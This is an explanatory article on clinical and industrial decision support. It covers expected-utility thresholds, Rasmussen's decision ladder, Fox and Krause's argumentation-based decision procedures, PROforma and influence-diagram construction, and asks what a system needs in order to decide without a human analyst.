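# Decision support in safety-critical settings, and what it takes for a system to decide without a human analyst

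## What does a human analyst do for a decision support system?

A decision support system is a computer system that gives a person information, options or recommendations for a decision. In a hospital, it may warn that two drugs interact or rank the treatments for an irregular heartbeat. In a power plant's control room, it may show operators which equipment they can still use after a fault. Both settings are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Besides reading the output, someone has to notice that a decision is needed, define what is being decided, supply the inputs and judge whether the answer makes sense. The term "human analyst" covers whoever does this, whether a specialist in decision methods or the doctor or operator who uses the system.

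### Advising, deciding and acting

A system advises when it puts options or a recommendation before a person who is free to reject them. It decides when its output settles the matter, even if a human hand then carries out the choice. It acts when it carries out the choice itself, as an automatic reactor shutdown does. (Engineers have finer scales of autonomy, which matter once one asks which decisions a system may take alone.)

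In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making it is blurred. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, describe messages to plant operators that range from neutral statements through advice, recommendations and instructions to direct orders. They add that the form of a message implicitly assigns authority and responsibility, independently of its content. An operator who must follow an emergency procedure exactly has little left to decide.

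*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which programs for health professionals fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the program must support the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure from published guidelines can meet these conditions. Software that searches patient data for signs of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and sounds an alarm does not, so it remains a device under the agency's oversight. Part of the FDA's reasoning is that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the software's output. A program that estimates a patient's risk of a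 future heart attack or stroke can avoid FDA oversight, but the same program predicting an event within the next 24 hours cannot. A system that officially only advises may therefore come close to making the decision when the professional has no time to check its advice.

### Probabilities, utilities and a ward patient

Classical decision theory has a definite answer to how one should choose under uncertainty. The statistician Dennis Lindley put it in three steps. First, express the uncertainties as probabilities. Second, express how good or bad each consequence would be as a number, its utility. Third, take the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

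expected utility of an option = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

Mathematical proofs support the rule, as well as intuition. According to *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, stated axioms for a rational person's preferences and proved from them that suitable numbers exist. The proofs do not give the numbers for a particular patient.

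Take a patient on a hospital ward who may have a severe infection. The doctor can start antibiotics now or hold off. Let holding off count as zero, whatever the patient's true condition. Treating an infected patient then gains 10 units, and treating an uninfected one costs 1 unit, for side effects and a wasted course of drugs. If *p* is the probability of infection, the expected utility of treating is

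10 × *p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

The expected utility of treatment is above zero, and treatment is therefore right, when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. At a probability of 5%, the expected utility is −0.45 and the doctor should hold off. At 20%, it is +1.2 and the doctor should treat, although the patient is probably not infected. The threshold is low because missing an infection is ten times as bad as treating one that is not there.

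### The work before the arithmetic

The sum takes one line. A person did a fair amount of work before anyone could write it.

First, a nurse noticed the patient's raised temperature and fast pulse and thought they were worth a second look. The formula can't help a patient nobody asks about. Then somebody chose the question. They could have asked whether she should have antibiotics now, why she was confused, or whether she should move to intensive care, and each question has its own options and numbers. Decision analysts regard this choice as the hard part. von Winterfeldt and Edwards, revising a textbook chapter after more than twenty years of further practice, still held that structuring the problem is the most important of the analyst's tasks and the least well understood. Their procedure has three steps: identify the problem, select an analytical approach, and refine the structure. In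 *Structuring decision problems*, von Winterfeldt and Fasolo (2009) re-examined it on a real dispute over policies to reduce people's exposure to electromagnetic fields from power lines, where few parts of the problem were defined in advance.

Somebody also listed the options in the ward example, which were to treat or to hold off. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a third option, a diagnostic test, and derives two thresholds: withhold treatment below the lower, treat at once above the upper, and test in between. Suppose, for illustration, that a quick test detects 80% of infections, gives a false alarm in 10% of uninfected patients, and reduces utility by 0.2 units through delay and discomfort. Testing first and treating only patients who test positive has an expected utility of 8.1*p* − 0.3, which is higher than that of either holding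 off or treating immediately when *p* is between about 4% and 24%. For every patient in that range, the original calculation is arithmetically correct but gives the wrong answer, because its list of options left out testing.

Finding the relevant knowledge is another of the analyst's jobs. Fox and Krause (1991), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, describe a patient with an abnormal finding who turns out to be taking a drug that can cause it as a side effect. This discovery changes which causes belong in the analysis, but someone has to think to check the drug chart first.

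The analyst also has to supply the numbers. Counted frequencies of symptoms and diseases are seldom available for the decision at hand, so the probability is often somebody's considered judgment. Utilities are even harder to set. Fox and Krause ask what the objective utility of life, death or pain could be, and note that people value things along several dimensions. For example, a drug may be painless, cheap and possible to take at home, while surgery succeeds more often. A person has to reduce all of this to two numbers, here 10 and 1. If the ward's doctors judged the harm of needless antibiotics to be 2 units instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 1/11 (about 9%) to 1/6 (about 17%), and a patient with a 12% chance of infection would go untreated.

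The analyst must also check whether the numbers can be trusted. A blood sample may belong to another patient, or a probability may come from a model built on younger and healthier people, and the formula will return an answer anyway. Finally, the analyst decides whether to act on what is known at nine o'clock or wait for the ten o'clock readings, and whether to reopen a decision already made.

The analyst does seven jobs: noticing the problem, choosing the question, listing the options, finding the relevant knowledge, providing the numbers, questioning those numbers, and deciding when to stop.

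Some evidence suggests that numerical probabilities matter less than their place in the theory implies. Fox and Krause report an earlier comparison of two diagnostic programs on the records of some 400 patients, each reliably diagnosed with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program calculated probabilities. The other used plain rules, such as one stating that an elderly patient with weight loss may have cancer. Both were right about 70% of the time, and the rule-based program used only half the available symptom data. But the researchers had chosen the five conditions beforehand, so neither program had to work out what the question was or which diagnoses to consider. The result suggests that a rough method can do well once the decision has been framed well, but it leaves open whether a program could do the framing. Fox and Krause also cite a later simulation in which a purely symbolic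 system diverged from a probabilistic one on uncommon diagnoses, those with a prior probability of 3% or less, which matters in safety-critical settings because an uncommon condition can be fatal.

### Rasmussen's ladder

The standard picture of the order in which these jobs arise comes from power stations. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Danish research establishment Risø, collected records of operators talking through their work while they started up thermal plants. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, arranged the steps between the first sign of trouble and the final action in what people now call the decision ladder. One leg goes up from a signal to an understanding of the situation, and the other comes down from a goal to an action. The right-hand column below applies the ladder to the ward patient.

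| Step | What the decision maker must settle | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Does anything need action? | A nurse notices fever and a fast pulse |
| Observe | What is going on? | She measures blood pressure and reads the chart |
| Identify | What lies behind it? | Infection, or a side effect of a drug |
| Interpret | What is the effect? | How the patient will fare if it is infection |
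| Evaluate | Which goal to choose? | Weigh the benefit of treating against its harm |
| Define task | Which change is appropriate? | Start antibiotics |
| Formulate procedure | How to do it? | Pick drug and dose, check for allergies |
| Execute | Carry out the actions | Give the first dose |

The expected-utility sum belongs in the top row of the ladder, evaluation. The other rows cover the work that must be done before the sum can be calculated, or after it.

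The full sequence in Rasmussen's ladder is the one a novice would have to follow, and he did not claim that experts go through every step. His operators mentioned very little planning and seemed to know what was going on. Skilled people go straight from a familiar pattern of readings to a familiar response, and reason step by step only when they recognise that something is uncertain or ambiguous. The ladder therefore has no separate step for doubting or stopping. Both depend on the operator sensing that something does not fit, and an operator who fails to sense it will take the shortcut anyway. Rasmussen thought this a likely source of trouble in rare plant faults, where operators stick to routines that have worked well in normal running.

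The decision ladder is useful for designing a system to replace the analyst because it lays out the steps that must be done, whoever does them. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) describes it as a tool for working out what must be done in a system, independently of how or by whom. Rasmussen and Goodstein say that the decision maker may be a human or a computer.

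### The gap that Fox and Krause saw

John Fox and Paul Krause worked at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, where their laboratory was building decision support systems for general practice and cancer care. In 1991 they argued that theorists' focus on how to evaluate and select options had drawn attention away from the rest of decision making. Decision theory covered how to settle a question but assumed that somebody had already posed it. They called this a serious omission from the theory. The builders of knowledge-based decision aids had not filled the gap either. Fox and Krause thought this was because such systems existed to assist, so their designers could rely on "knowledgeable users to critically supervise the decision process".

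Instead, they proposed questions that a decision maker should be able to ask itself. What is the problem, and what do I need to know or do? What do I know that is relevant? What are the possible options, and how could I find out? What justifies this belief, and is the argument for it still valid? Am I thinking about this decision in the right way? These questions closely match the analyst's jobs.

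The charge needs qualifying because decision analysts knew about these jobs. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards had published their chapter on structuring in 1986. But analysts had a craft for trained people working with clients, which gives a programmer little to implement.

### Why hand these jobs to a machine at all?

Fox and Krause's scientific motive was to understand the limits of what decision systems can do. They also cited "practical reasons", which they did not explain but which are not hard to guess.

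Sometimes there is too little time for a human analyst. Rasmussen and Goodstein note that some abnormal events in large plants require such fast reactions, or have such serious consequences, that designers cannot leave control to people. Sometimes no person is there. Fox and Krause give the example of HOMER, a simulated submersible that is told to collect a package from a pier, finds a large ship across its course, and has to recognise what this means and replan by itself. Sometimes there are too many cases. One of the FDA's examples is software that checks a patient's glucose readings every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. A hospital with 400 patients that asked the infection question hourly would ask it 9,600 times a day, and no ward has enough doctors to frame the question from scratch each time.

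*Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999) makes a respectable case against full automation. It reviews attempts in artificial intelligence, operations research and management science, and finds that they generally fell short and that the tools were most useful alongside a human expert. Kaliardos and Hansman observe that people are often in a decision system precisely because nobody can write down an explicit measure of a good decision. They also accept that people are sometimes too slow or too unreliable to make the final decision. Their review covers the rule-based programs and optimisation methods of the time, so it cannot settle what later systems can do, but the problem of lacking an explicit measure does not depend on the technology.

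Rasmussen and Goodstein's objection, that designers cannot foresee every disturbance, is harder to answer. An automatic shutdown works without an analyst on the spot because engineers did the analyst's work years earlier, when they picked the dangerous events, chose the measurements that define them and fixed the response. A system that relies on what its designers foresaw risks giving trivial answers in common situations and wrong ones in rare events. Rasmussen and Goodstein concluded that the operator should stay on site as the designer's representative and have better tools.

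Fox and Krause drew the opposite conclusion from much the same difficulty. Because nobody can specify every decision in advance, they wanted a system that could both raise and resolve questions about its surroundings and its own actions, and they divided that ability into six requirements. On the ward, such a program would have to identify the feverish patient unprompted, raise the possibility of infection, propose the test, check the drug chart, flag a doubtful blood result, and determine when to stop investigating and treat.

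## What must a system be able to do to decide without an analyst?

Fox and Krause defined an agent as deciding autonomously when it can "pose and resolve questions" of two kinds: what is happening around it, and which actions would serve its goals. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. For the ward patient, the first kind includes whether she has an infection, and the second includes whether to give her antibiotics now. A program that works out 11*p* − 1 when a doctor types in *p* resolves the question about antibiotics, but it doesn't pose the question, because the doctor has already done so.

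*A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) quotes Lindley himself as accepting that expected-utility theory "can give no scientific advice" about when someone needs to decide or what is relevant to framing the decision.

The definition sets no standard of quality, so a program that posed its own questions and got most of the answers wrong would still satisfy it. It does require flexibility, because Fox and Krause thought that practical environments can develop in far more ways than anyone could list in advance. New information can arrive at any moment, and it may raise a new problem, undermine one of the program's beliefs, or show that a pending decision can be made without further inquiry.

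### The six requirements

Fox and Krause's central device is the symbolic decision procedure, an explicit, stored description of the knowledge needed to define, organise and make a decision. They wanted the decision to be an object that the program could look up, fill in and reason about, whereas an ordinary program might just have "if fever, consider antibiotics" somewhere in its code. Their six requirements describe what a program would do with such objects, and the ward patient can illustrate them.

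1. It must observe and interpret its environment and recognise that a decision is needed. A temperature of 38.9 °C arrives and the program marks it as abnormal.
2. It must represent goals and decisions explicitly. Each decision is a template with slots: the conditions that call for it, the bodies of knowledge that bear on it, the kinds of argument that count, and the criteria for proposing an option.
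3. It must classify the decision. If an observation is abnormal and its cause is unknown, the program needs a decision of the class "diagnosis". That class fills the slots with knowledge about symptoms and with causal arguments.
4. It must initiate the decision in its context. The program makes a copy of the diagnosis template and adds this patient's name and details.
5. It must guide the decision. The filled slots tell the program which information to seek, and a general piece of advice, to propose possible causes of a symptom as possible diagnoses, brings in infection and drug reaction as options.
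6. It must end the decision when appropriate. The program opened the diagnosis because it could not confirm the cause of an abnormal finding, so it can close the diagnosis once it confirms one.

Using one condition to both open and close the decision keeps the design simple, but it would cause trouble on a ward. A blood culture, the test that could confirm an infection, commonly takes a day or more because the laboratory has to wait for bacteria to grow. The diagnosis would stay open while the patient got worse. The program would therefore need another decision, of the class "treatment", with criteria that allow it to act on an unconfirmed diagnosis. Fox and Krause wrote out sample slots only for diagnosis and described the rest as work in progress.

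They also sketched a four-layer architecture. The lowest layer holds knowledge of the application, such as which drugs cause fever. The second holds knowledge about decisions, and the third is the symbolic decision procedure. These three layers only draw conclusions. The top layer operates over time, responding to events, starting and stopping decisions, and keeping the current beliefs and goals up to date.

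### How arguments combine

To choose between options, the program constructs arguments, each made up of a claim, a sign and grounds. The sign is the argument's effect on the claim, which in the simplest version is confirmed, eliminated, supported or opposed. The grounds are the facts the argument started from and the theory that connects them to the claim. Two arguments with the same sign but different grounds count as separate.

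Suppose the program has assembled these for the ward patient:

| Claim | Sign | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Supported | She has a fever; infections cause fever |
| Infection | Opposed | Her white-cell count is normal; severe infection usually changes it |
| Drug reaction | Supported | She started a new drug on Monday; that drug can cause fever |
| Transfusion reaction | Eliminated | She has not had a transfusion |

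Four rules then assign each claim to one or more classes of belief:

- A claim is conceivable if no argument eliminates it.
- It is possible if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
- It is plausible if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- It is confirmed if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

The program eliminates the transfusion reaction. It has found no arguments for or against a blood clot in the lung, so that is only conceivable. Infection is possible, but the white-cell count keeps it from being plausible. The drug reaction is plausible because it has arguments for it and none against it. If the blood culture then grows bacteria, that result adds a confirming argument, and infection becomes confirmed.

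The rules have some odd consequences. A single opposing argument keeps a claim out of the plausible class, however many arguments support it. After the culture, infection is therefore confirmed and possible but still not plausible, because the white-cell argument remains. An eliminating argument always overrides a confirming one, since a claim has to be conceivable before it can be confirmed. Fox and Krause conceded that the classes were fairly coarse, but reported that the four signs were adequate in the Oxford System of Medicine, their decision support system for general practice, and in a version of it for cancer care.

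A program can also count the arguments for and against each option. Fox and Krause suggested choosing the option with the largest ratio of arguments for to arguments against, but this ratio is undefined when an option has no arguments against it. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool instead subtract the number of arguments against from the number for. Before the culture result arrives, infection scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the drug reaction scores 1 − 0 = 1, so counting also favours the drug reaction.

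Fox and Krause divided the knowledge base into separate theories (causal, anatomical, statistical and so on) because nobody could guarantee that the theories would agree. In standard logic, a single contradiction makes it possible to prove anything, so a program with inconsistent knowledge is useless. Storing arguments separately avoids this. In *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (1993), Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson gave the example of a small database stating that cells normally stop growing, that tumour cells are cells, and that tumour cells do not stop growing. When asked whether a particular tumour cell stops growing, their program finds one supporting argument that it does and one conclusive argument that it doesn't, and the conclusive argument prevails.

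The same paper added a way for arguments to attack each other's grounds. An argument is discounted if another argument, itself undefeated, counts against something it depends on. On the ward, the white-cell argument relies on the blood sample having come from this patient. If the laboratory reports that two samples were swapped, that argument is discounted, and a program that combines only undefeated arguments moves infection up from possible to plausible. A bare probability of infection would give the program no means of knowing which part of its reasoning the swapped sample had spoiled. (How a system should withdraw everything that followed from a bad input is a larger problem, and the subject of a long literature on belief revision.)

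### The domino model

Weighing arguments is only one part of the decision cycle, and by 1997 Fox's group had extended the scheme into the domino model. The model has six kinds of state: beliefs about the situation, goals, candidate solutions, commitments, plans and actions. Arrows between the states represent the processes that produce one from another. Argumentation is the process that links candidate solutions to commitments.

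On the ward, the belief that the patient has an unexplained fever leads the program to set the goal of finding the cause. It proposes candidate causes and makes a commitment based on the arguments for and against them. If the commitment is to a belief, such as "she has an infection", the program adds it to its stored beliefs and sets a new goal, to treat the infection. It then repeats the process with treatments as the candidates. This time the commitment is to a plan, which breaks down into actions such as giving the first dose. The actions produce new observations, which may reopen a question the program had settled. Diagnosis and treatment are thus two passes through the same cycle, a connection the 1991 sketch had not worked out.

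Fox, Cooper and Glasspool tried the cycle in a simulation with three programs. One held patient records, another, agent C, covered cardiology, and the third, agent S, covered drug safety. Given that an elderly patient, Mrs Smith, had chest pain, agent C inferred a possible heart attack and raised the goals of preventing clots and relieving pain. It found two drugs that would do both, aspirin and clopidogrel, and chose aspirin because it was cheaper. Because a heart attack is dangerous, agent C marked the decision as provisional, which triggered a rule that raised a goal to consult agent S.

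Agent S ran its own cycle. It had a general rule that a treatment known to worsen a condition the patient already has should count against that treatment, and it had information that aspirin worsens gastritis. It requested the patient's record, found gastritis, and recommended clopidogrel. Agent C then requested the reasons, added the new argument to its own, and changed its preference.

In this simulation, a program questioned its own decision and reversed it without prompting from a person, which no expected-utility formula would do by itself. But the experiment used only one invented case, which the authors said was not meant to be medically realistic. They had also written both the rule that sent agent C for a second opinion and the fact that the opinion depended on. The simulation shows that the cycle can run, but it does not measure how often the cycle would catch mistakes its designers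 had not anticipated.

The 2013 paper restates the model as ten functions that any such decision maker has to perform in some way:

- maintaining beliefs
- raising goals
- generating options
- constructing reasons
- aggregating reasons
- committing to an option
- carrying out plans
- acting
- monitoring the environment
- learning

The list specifies each function's inputs and outputs but leaves the method open. Belief maintenance, for instance, could use probabilities or logic. Because the list is so general, it predicts little. Its authors acknowledged that it cannot be falsified as a theory of human decision making, and they were sure that it was incomplete. It is more useful as a checklist to compare with an actual system.

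### PROforma

The system that Fox's group built most with was PROforma, a computer language for describing clinical decisions and the work around them. Sutton and Fox (2003), in *The Syntax and Semantics of the PROforma Guideline Modeling Language*, published its definition. A PROforma program is a network of tasks, of which there are four types:

| Task type | What it does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
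| Enquiry | Obtains information from a person, a device or a database | Get temperature, white-cell count and drug chart |
| Decision | Builds and weighs arguments for and against a set of options | Infection or drug reaction? |
| Action | Does something in the outside world | Take blood for culture |
| Plan | Groups other tasks, in sequence or in parallel | Treat, then check again in six hours |

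All four inherit properties from a general task called a keystone, including the task's goal, the events that trigger it and the preconditions that must hold before it starts. A decision adds a list of options, schemas for constructing arguments, and rules for choosing. In Arezzo, a commercial tool for running PROforma, a goal is a verb and an object, such as "manage: hypertension". The software ends a task as soon as its goal comes true, and skips the task if the goal is already true.

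Each option in a PROforma decision can carry a rule that states when the program may recommend it. According to Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, a program configured to run autonomously commits to the option automatically when the rule is satisfied. Changing a setting can therefore be enough to move the program from advising to deciding, but it doesn't make the program any better at noticing problems or finding options.

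In practice, people have usually remained part of the process. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, a 2006 study of the language in use, describes an engine that tracks which tasks are done and which remain, while outside actors such as clinicians generally carry out the actions. The UK's National Health Service used PROforma in its telephone and online service for directing patients to the right care.

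### Four hundred patients

The early evidence for this approach came from *Alternatives to Bayes?* (Fox, Barber and Bardhan, 1980), the comparison mentioned earlier, in which a rule-based program and a probabilistic one did about equally well on some 400 gastrointestinal patients. The probabilistic program used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule-based program added up the arguments for and against each condition and chose the condition with the strongest support. Its rules were modelled closely on how clinicians think and contained no figures for how strongly a symptom was associated with a disease.

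Fox and Krause noted that the programs' accuracy of about 70% was not unusually low for the field, because a patient's history alone often leaves much uncertain. The rules needed only half the symptom data, which is relevant to Fox and Krause's fifth requirement, guiding the decision. A program that can identify which facts bear on which options can skip questions about the rest, which means fewer tests and less delay on a busy ward.

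The study tested only part of one of the six requirements for deciding without an analyst. Both programs were given the question and the five possible answers. They didn't have to notice that anything was wrong, because the patients had already come to a doctor with stomach trouble. No treatment depended on the results.

An accuracy of 70% also doesn't show which patients a program got wrong. Each program misdiagnosed roughly 120 people. A missed cancer lowers accuracy by the same amount as a missed case of simple indigestion, although the missed cancer could be fatal. Two programs with the same accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how much harm they did.

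It is also uncertain whether the finding extends to other diseases. Fox and Krause acknowledged well-documented differences in performance among numerical methods, citing Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1990), which tested several of them in a large expert system for diagnosing lymph-node disease. They complained that theorists had paid less attention to comparing precise methods with imprecise ones. In a later simulation, the two approaches diverged on uncommon diagnoses. The study concluded that the symbolic approach would be at no disadvantage as long as it could detect those diagnoses, though that is a large condition in a safety-critical setting.

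### Strength of evidence and size of stakes

A critic trained in decision theory would object that the four signs discard information. A high fever and a slight one both "support" infection, and a test that is wrong half the time can count against it as much as a test that is wrong once in a thousand.

Fox and Krause replied that precise numbers are often unavailable, and that invented ones give the result "illusory precision". They added that anyone who does have probabilities can use them as signs without changing the rest of the framework. The 1993 paper works this out for a patient who is elderly and has lost weight. Suppose one argument gives 0.7 support for cancer and another gives 0.5. If they are independent, the combined support is

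0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85

Both figures were chosen arbitrarily, and the symptoms were treated as independent for the sake of the example. The formula also counts only supporting arguments, which Fox and his co-authors called a defect. They proposed totalling the arguments for and against separately before comparing them. *The CREDO stack*, a 2016 summary by Fox named after the research programme, went further and described Bayesian schemes as a special form of argumentation.

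This reply works mathematically, and the framework can account for strength of evidence if somebody supplies the strengths. But supplying those numbers was one of the analyst's jobs, so a system without an analyst needs another source for them.

A system must also account for the size of the stakes, which is harder. Before the patient's culture result arrives, infection is possible and a drug reaction is plausible. If the true probability of infection is 15%, the expected utility of antibiotics on the earlier figures is 11 × 0.15 − 1 = +0.65, so the doctor should treat. A program that acted on the most credible diagnosis, a drug reaction, would stop the new drug and withhold antibiotics.

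Fox and Krause's design does not force that mistake, because treatment is a separate decision with its own arguments. But counting arguments can still lead to a bad decision, because it gives the risk of death the same weight as a wasted course of drugs. There is one argument for antibiotics, which is that an untreated infection might kill her. There are two against, which are that the drugs have side effects and that the course may be wasted. The program therefore decides against treatment.

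Fox and Krause wanted to reason about values with principles, some stating what *must* be done and others what *ought* to be done. A rule that the program must treat any possible life-threatening infection would save this patient, but it would also give antibiotics to a patient whose chance of infection was 1%, where the expected utility is −0.89. To tell the two patients apart, the program needs at least a rough estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

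Fox, Cooper and Glasspool's own rule for commitment still requires quantities. It says an agent should commit to its preferred option if further information would not change the preference, or if getting that information would cost more than making the wrong decision. Someone therefore has to put the cost of a test and the cost of an error on a common scale, which utilities provide. PROforma lets its users give arguments different strengths, but choosing strengths that reflect stakes as well as evidence is much the same as choosing utilities.

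*An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (2019) points out that the logic behind Fox's arguments agrees with Dempster–Shafer theory, a numerical theory of belief. This agreement is reassuring about a program's conclusions, but it gives no assurance about the actions the program takes. The paper's own framework aims instead for choices that are consistent with the classical theory of choice.

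The case against utilities has some merit, however. In *Modelling Clinical Goals*, Fox, Alabassi and colleagues respond to an older proposal by Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle that a goal is simply a state with positive utility. They doubt that a single number can capture a goal such as keeping a patient's blood sugar within safe limits for several hours before starting treatment. That goal has a condition, a duration and a place in a sequence. Its utility measures only how much it is worth, so a program given nothing else could not determine when the goal had been met.

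### Knowledge written by hand

The most practical objection is that a program can only construct arguments from what its developers thought to write down. Everything in the ward example depends on somebody having told the program that infections cause fever, that the new drug can too, and that a normal white-cell count is evidence against infection. Rasmussen and Goodstein's worry about unforeseen events applies directly here.

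Fox and Krause argued that qualitative knowledge is cheaper to write because collecting large amounts of numerical data is expensive. Fox has also reported that clinicians without programming experience find PROforma easy to understand, and that many have used it to write working models of their own expertise. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge*, a 2020 paper, describes how PROforma was used early in the pandemic to turn guidance on COVID-19 into a working program.

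*Modelling Clinical Goals*, by Fox, Alabassi and colleagues, observes that medical guidelines seldom state the goals behind their recommendations, because guideline writers expect trained readers to know the goals and to see when a recommendation does not fit. A program that follows a guideline has the recommendation but not the trained reader's judgment about when it applies.

They tried to recover the missing goals for breast cancer care. A breast surgeon had helped to define 222 services, from arranging a scan to discharging a patient, and the team wrote a sentence stating the goal of each. Only three goals were about avoiding something, and none stated which goal should take priority if two conflicted. Yet avoiding harm is central to cancer treatment, because surgery, radiotherapy and drugs can all be life-threatening. The team suspected that routine protocols emphasise tasks over the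 reasons for them, that their own method had missed something, or that priorities were too obvious to clinicians to mention. Even a careful team working with a specialist had produced a list of goals that an unsupervised program could not use to decide what to avoid or what to sacrifice.

### Reflection

To check whether a belief is still justified, or whether it is approaching a decision in the right way, a system has to reason about its own beliefs, arguments, knowledge and decisions. Fox and Krause called this reflection and described it as perhaps the most difficult and most fascinating theoretical challenge they faced. Classical decision procedures offered little help with it.

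In the ward example, "Her white-cell count is normal, so infection is less likely" is an argument about the patient, and the 1993 machinery can handle an argument about that argument, such as "The samples were swapped, so ignore the white-cell count." Now suppose her blood pressure is falling while the program compares causes of fever. The program should conclude that diagnosis can wait and that someone should stabilise her first. No argument about infection or drug reactions leads to that conclusion, because all of them assume that diagnosis is the right question to work on. The program would need a description of the question it was working on, some knowledge of when that question is the wrong one, and a way to find a better one.

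Fox and Krause's partial answer was to make assumptions explicit. If a program has a record that it is treating the problem as diagnosis, and of the conditions under which this makes sense, it can in principle detect when a condition fails. Somebody still has to write down the conditions, so reflection has the same limit as the rest of the knowledge base. The record would omit any assumption the designers did not know they were making.

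The group did not get far with a general theory. They first planned a language for "meta-argumentation", in which arguments could themselves be argued about. By 1993 Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson had moved the ideas of attack and defeat into the step that combines arguments, which they considered more coherent. This made the mathematics tidier, but it covers doubts about individual arguments and not doubts about the question. Around 2014, in an earlier overview also called *The CREDO stack*, Fox still knew of little theory and few tools for building reflective agents. He proposed a new programme, ARIA, in which an agent would always keep track of what it believed and intended, and why, but he thought the task was too large for a single group.

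Other gaps were more mundane. In 2013, Fox, Cooper and Glasspool compared PROforma with their ten functions and found that it could retrieve options from a knowledge base but not work out new ones. It had no specific support for monitoring the environment, although programmers could build this from general features of the language, and the language standard did not support learning. Recovery from failure was also unsolved. If a drug fails to lower a patient's blood pressure, *Modelling Clinical Goals* proposes searching for another task with the same goal and checking that it suits the patient and that its effects don't interfere with later steps in the plan. With the group's experimental tools at the time, a person had to assemble the replacement by hand.

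By 2020 there was a fuller demonstration, Pathfinder, which Fox describes in a third overview, *The CREDO stack*. Pathfinder is a PROforma program for the care of people with suspected or proven COVID-19. It updates its beliefs continuously, weighs COVID-19 against ordinary pneumonia and a dozen other diagnoses, recommends tests and treatments, and can revise a care plan when circumstances change. Fox says that it could technically commit to decisions by itself, but it makes recommendations for a person to approve. It was weak at explaining its plans, including what it had done so far and the reasons for its next step, and nobody had yet tried it in clinical use. Fox cites 16 published trials in which other PROforma systems outperformed clinicians, but he also writes that the PROforma language and the group's 2003 list of the abilities an autonomous agent needs both have to be extended.

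Pathfinder's list of diagnoses came from people who had read the guidance of March and April 2020. A patient with an unlisted disease would have been compared only with the listed ones.

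## Can probabilistic model building or language models frame a decision?

Two other approaches try to build a new frame for each case, rather than rely on a fixed list of options like Pathfinder's. In the early 1990s, decision theorists wrote programs that assemble a probabilistic model of a decision from stored general knowledge. More recently, researchers have asked large language models to list the possibilities and supply the numbers.

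The decision theorists' programs address Fox and Krause's objection that probabilistic methods need somebody to draw the links between options and evidence in advance, although those links change with the context. In a footnote, Fox and Krause thank an anonymous referee for pointing out that work to correct this was under way. In *From knowledge bases to decision models*, Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992) conceded, citing Fox, that a system that supports a broad range of decisions must also help to formulate them.

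### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision that a computer can solve. It has nodes for decisions, for uncertain events (chance nodes) and for how good the result is (the value node), and its arrows show what depends on what. Wellman and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine reported to be smoking. The airline can replace it at once, which is expensive but will probably keep the flight on schedule, or try a repair with the engine still on the aircraft, which is probably cheaper but may fail and cause a delay.

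| Node | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Replace or repair? | Decision | The smoke report, which the airline already has |
| Type of fault | Chance | Nothing else in the diagram |
| Smoke report | Chance | Type of fault |
| Aircraft ready on time | Chance | Type of fault and the airline's choice |
| Value | Value | Readiness and the cost of the chosen work |

Each chance node has a table of probabilities behind it. In their table for one type of airliner, the DC-10, an engine with a bearing fault gives heavy smoke 75% of the time, moderate smoke 20% and none 5%. Without the fault, the figures are 1%, 10% and 89%. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of engines have a bearing fault. After a report of heavy smoke, the probability of the fault is

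(0.75 × 0.02) / (0.75 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 60%

After moderate smoke, the probability of a faulty bearing is only about 4%. Suppose replacing the engine costs 10 units, trying a repair costs 2, and a repair tried on a faulty bearing fails and adds 20 units of delay. The expected cost of trying the repair is then 14.1 units after heavy smoke and 2.8 after moderate smoke. The airline should replace the engine in the first case and try the repair in the second.

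### Assembling a diagram for one case

An analyst who works on a single flight can take the spare parts in stock, the time until departure and the age of the aircraft as given. A program that serves a whole fleet can't, and nobody could draw a diagram for every combination. Breese's program ALTERID therefore stores general statements, such as the smoke table for any DC-10, and builds a diagram when a user asks for one. For a decision, it works like this:

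1. The user names a quantity to optimise, such as cost, time or a utility. The program constructs a value function, which states what that quantity depends on.
2. It works backwards through the stored causes, from the value to the aircraft's readiness and from there to the fault. Where the knowledge base marks a variable as under the decision maker's control, that variable becomes a decision. The search stops at anything with a known value or a stored prior probability.
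3. It works forwards from each variable it has found, looking for evidence. This step brings in the smoke report.
4. It checks the value function from time to time and prunes variables that turn out not to matter.
5. It calculates which choice has the best expected value, given what the decision maker will know at the time.

ALTERID requires a probability for every combination of causes, but experts often know only the effect of each cause alone. Goldman's language FRAIL3 fills in the missing probabilities using standard assumptions. If jaundice alone produces yellow skin with probability *p*, a second liver condition does so with probability *q*, and the two act independently, then together they produce it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. Fox's group used the same formula to combine two independent arguments for cancer.

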